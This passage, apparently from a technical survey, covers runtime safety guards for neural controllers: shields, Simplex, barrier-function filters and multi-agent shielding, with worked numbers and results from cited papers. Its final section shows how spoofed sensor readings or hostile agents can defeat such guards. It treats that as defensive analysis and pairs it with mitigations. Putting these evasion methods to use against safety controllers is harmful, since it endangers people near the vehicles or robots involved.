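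Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* that a shield, which can only remove options, can't get a network past an obstacle that was missing from the network's training. They instead distil the network into a decision tree and compute a new controller that is correct by construction and matches the tree's choices as often as possible. For example, their simulated taxi collects passengers much as the network would, but also visits a petrol station at fixed intervals, which the network never learned to do. The new controller doesn't need the network at run time.

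### The smallest safe change

Simplex replaces the network's action completely, even if a small correction would do. A barrier-function filter makes only the correction. It uses a function h of the state that is positive when the system has room to spare and zero at the limit, and it requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. (The general condition replaces γh with any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.)

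Suppose a car is g metres behind another that drives at constant speed, and is closing at w metres per second. It can brake at up to b and must stay at least d metres away. Braking removes the closing speed within w²/2b metres, so the car is safe if w²/2b ≤ g − d. This gives the barrier function

h = S − w, where S = √(2b(g − d))

If the car accelerates at u, then w changes at the rate u and g at the rate −w. The barrier condition becomes

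u ≤ γ(S − w) − bw/S

With b = 5, d = 5, γ = 0.5 and a gap of 45 metres, S is 20. If the network asks for an acceleration of 1, the filter responds as follows:

| Closing speed | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 20 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The car can always satisfy the condition, which never requires more than full braking because w never exceeds S while h is at least 0.

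In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) use the same kind of function for two agents that can both brake, but they use it to decide when each agent switches to its backup and which actions the backup may take. Because real controllers act at intervals, h could fall below zero between two decisions. Their module therefore switches early, with a margin equal to the fastest rate at which h can fall multiplied by the length of a step. They calculate this rate at the start of the step, but h can fall faster later in the step, so a strict proof would need a slightly larger margin.

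### One guard for the team or one for each agent

A single shield that monitors the whole team can coordinate all the agents, but its table grows exponentially with their number. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj et al., 2021) compares a central shield with "factored" shields that each monitor one block of the map. An agent can cross into another block only if the shields for both blocks allow it. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

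On four grid maps, two agents learned to reach their targets without neural networks:

| Map | No shield: reward / collisions | Central shield: reward | Factored shields: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 / 0.4 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 / 0.2 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 30.4 / 0.9 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 84.8 / 0.3 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Both kinds of shield prevented all collisions. The central shield raised the reward on three maps, perhaps because unsafe actions had disrupted learning without it. Agents with factored shields earned less than those with the central one, partly because crossing between blocks causes delays. Larger penalties for collisions were no substitute for a shield. With a simpler learning algorithm, they made agents on two of the maps stop pursuing their targets.

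ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps, but factored shields worked for four neural agents. Without shields, the four agents collided about 207 times in 20,000 training runs of one task and 14,419 times in another. The shielded agents never collided, though they earned less reward in the second task.

In Distributed Simplex, every agent has its own backup controller and decision module and reacts only to neighbours it can sense. Mehmood and colleagues simulated a flock of 15 agents that followed a hand-written rule of attraction, repulsion and matching speeds. Unguarded agents repeatedly came too close to each other during the first 40 seconds, while no guarded pair did, and the guarded flock settled after about 18 seconds. On average, guarded agents spent only 2.47% of the time under the backup. These results come from one pair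 of simulations, and the guarded controller wasn't a neural network. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the guarded controller works, but a badly trained network might trigger the backup far more often.

Engineers can also train a network to compute the barrier function. A graph neural network suits teams because it treats nearby agents as nodes of a graph, so it accepts any number of neighbours. However, training checks the barrier condition only on sampled states. In 2021, Qin and colleagues trained controllers for teams with a loss function that penalises violations of a barrier condition. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) that this encourages safety without guaranteeing it. A learned barrier becomes a verified guard only if someone proves that the condition holds in every state, which again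 requires verifying a network.

### What each guard assumes about the others

Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each car in a platoon to keep its distance to the car ahead between 0 and 200 metres. Without assumptions about the car behind, no such shield exists for a car that is being followed, because the follower could hit it and bring it to a standstill, leaving it unable to control the distance ahead. A shield does exist if the follower is assumed never to crash into the car, and the follower's own shield guarantees this.

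Such assumptions must not be circular. Suppose drone A's guard allows every action on the assumption that drone B's guard will prevent a collision, and B's guard allows every action on the same assumption about A's. Each guard is correct under its assumption, but the drones can still collide. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by ordering the cars. The last car's guard needs no such assumption, and each of the other guards depends only on assumptions about cars further back.

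A shield for one car took 6.5 seconds to compute and was reused for all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten. A central shield for a platoon of three was less than 3% complete after 12 hours, when the computation was stopped.

No shielded platoon crashed in the tests. Controllers were scored on the total distance between cars over a run, where lower is better. The best total with shields was 26,435. The best neural controllers without shields reached 16,854 by keeping the cars very close together, at some risk of a crash. If the total adds up nine gaps once a second for 100 seconds, the average gaps were about 29 and 19 metres. The difference can't be attributed to the shields alone, because the shielded controllers were not networks and learned in a different way. In a second task, a chemical plant with ten production units, the shielded controllers had the lower cost, 172 compared with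 291.

Guards for pairs of agents can also conflict. Suppose three drones fly along a line, the rear one closing on the middle one and the middle one closing on the front one, with h = 0 for both pairs. The middle drone has to brake as hard as it can to avoid the front one and accelerate as hard as it can to avoid the rear one. Either pair alone could avoid a collision, but the three together can't. The safety theorem for Distributed Simplex relies on each backup finding an action that satisfies the conditions for all its neighbours, but the proof doesn't show that such an action always exists.

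Guards can cause a deadlock even if they never conflict. If two drones with barrier filters fly straight at each other, both slow down and stop at the minimum distance. Each network still outputs a forward command, but each filter allows only zero acceleration. Like drones A and B at the start, they stay safe but never arrive. A fixed priority order can resolve this. Brorholt and colleagues describe an earlier method in which nearby agents exchange their planned paths and give way by rank, but it requires immediate communication and predictable motion. A central guard can avoid some deadlocks by planning for everyone. With Black-Box Simplex, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle and all reached their targets, although the module overrode them 10 times. They stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the limit of 1.7.

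If the engineer doesn't control the other agents, treating them as hostile can make the task impossible. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a bus that must travel between two stations while a taxi uses the same roads. A hostile taxi can block the bus. If the engineer instead assumes that the taxi follows a decision tree distilled from its own network, a safe controller for the bus can exist. The guarantee fails wherever the taxi does something the tree doesn't predict.

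### Carrying a proof over to a network

The cruise-control proof by Loos and colleagues allows any acceleration that leaves the car able to stop in time. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a similar rule for a highway car whose reaction time and braking power may vary within limits, then transfers the proof to a neural network in three steps.

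First, they described a controller that, like the network, gives one score each to braking, keeping speed and accelerating, and they added the checks from the written rule. They proved that this controller refines the original, meaning that it can reach only states the original can reach. It therefore inherits the original's safety proof, which covers a trip of any length.

Second, they used the tool ModelPlex to turn the rule into a formula that tests whether a given action is safe for given inputs. In their simplest example, a car must keep its position p positive and chooses a velocity v at least every T seconds. The formula is p + Tv > 0. At p = 10 and T = 0.5, it allows any velocity above −20.

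Third, they applied the formula to the network in three ways. A monitor replaces unsafe actions with a fallback, as in Simplex. A shield picks the safe action that the network rates highest. A verifier searches in advance for states where the network's own action violates the formula. If there are none, the network needs no guard. This verifier must be able to handle the curved boundary of the braking condition.

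Prebet and colleagues tested one network in 1,000 runs in which the car ahead braked hard. Without a guard, the network's car crashed in 99.6% of the runs, but it never crashed with the monitor or the shield. Guarding also raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5. Hard braking was rare in the network's training simulator, so the network hadn't learned to respond to it.

A second network, trained with more emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 such runs, so it would have passed ordinary testing. But the verifier found 11,059 regions of unsafe decisions, and simulations starting from these regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car ahead braked hard. This is strong evidence for keeping the guard even after a network has done well in tests.

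The work also shows how a proof can fail to match the system it is meant for. In the simulator's original setup, the "brake" command only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up towards a new target of 15 when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues had to change the setup before their proof applied. Even then, the car braked fully but still crashed from some of the verifier's starting points, because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse.

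### False data in the guard's inputs

A guard limits the effect of errors that an attacker causes through inputs only the network uses, such as camera images. But the guard has its own inputs, and the proofs above depend on those being correct. None of these experiments tests a guard with falsified inputs, so the barrier example has to serve as an illustration.

If the true gap is 35 metres and the closing speed is 16 metres per second, the filter requires braking at about 4 metres per second squared. If an attacker makes the sensor show 58 metres instead, the filter no longer requires any braking, and the network may keep the car moving towards the one ahead at the same speed. An attacker can also cause unnecessary braking. If the true gap is 100 metres but the sensor shows 31, the filter makes the car brake almost at full force on an open road.

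A guard can also stop working when a reading falls outside the range its proof covers. Prebet and colleagues' shield intervenes only in states that the proof covers, and their simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. This would have switched the shield off, so they changed its limits. An attacker who could falsify the speed reading could presumably exploit the same weakness. A safer design would brake when a reading is impossible.

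Margins protect against bounded errors. If the gap reading can be wrong by up to 5 metres, the filter can subtract 5 metres before using it, and brake fully if the result leaves no safe option. A smaller gap always gives a stricter limit, so an action that meets the barrier condition for the reduced gap also meets it for the true gap. This certifies safety for the whole run, as long as the physics matches the model and the filter acts continuously. An attacker who can shift the reading by up to 5 metres can still make the car keep up to 10 metres more distance than necessary, because the filter subtracts 5 metres from a reading that the attacker has already lowered by 5.

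Mehmood and colleagues tried a similar check in Black-Box Simplex with seven simulated robots whose positions and speeds were each uncertain by up to 0.1. The module computed every state the robots could reach under a plan, which took about 1.5 milliseconds. Because speed is uncertain, each robot's range of possible positions grows over time. After 12 steps of 0.3 seconds, each robot could be 0.46 from its predicted position, so two robots could be 0.92 closer together than planned, which is more than half the required separation of 1.7. The test measured computing time for random errors in one scenario and doesn't show how often the robots would still complete their task.

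Margins soon become impractical as errors grow. A dense swarm, for example, may not have room to allow for the 10-metre GPS errors used in the attacks on drone swarms. Because a guard needs only a few inputs, an engineer can give it its own radar to measure the gap and closing speed. An attacker then has to deceive that radar as well as the network's sensors.

Hostile agents can defeat a guard too. In the platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, one hostile car at the back breaks the assumption behind the proof for every car ahead of it. Distributed Simplex divides collision avoidance equally between two agents, so it leaves enough room only if both brake. If one keeps its speed, the other has to brake and back away alone, which takes twice the distance. A guard could leave that much room from the start, but the agents would then have to stay further apart even when they all cooperate.
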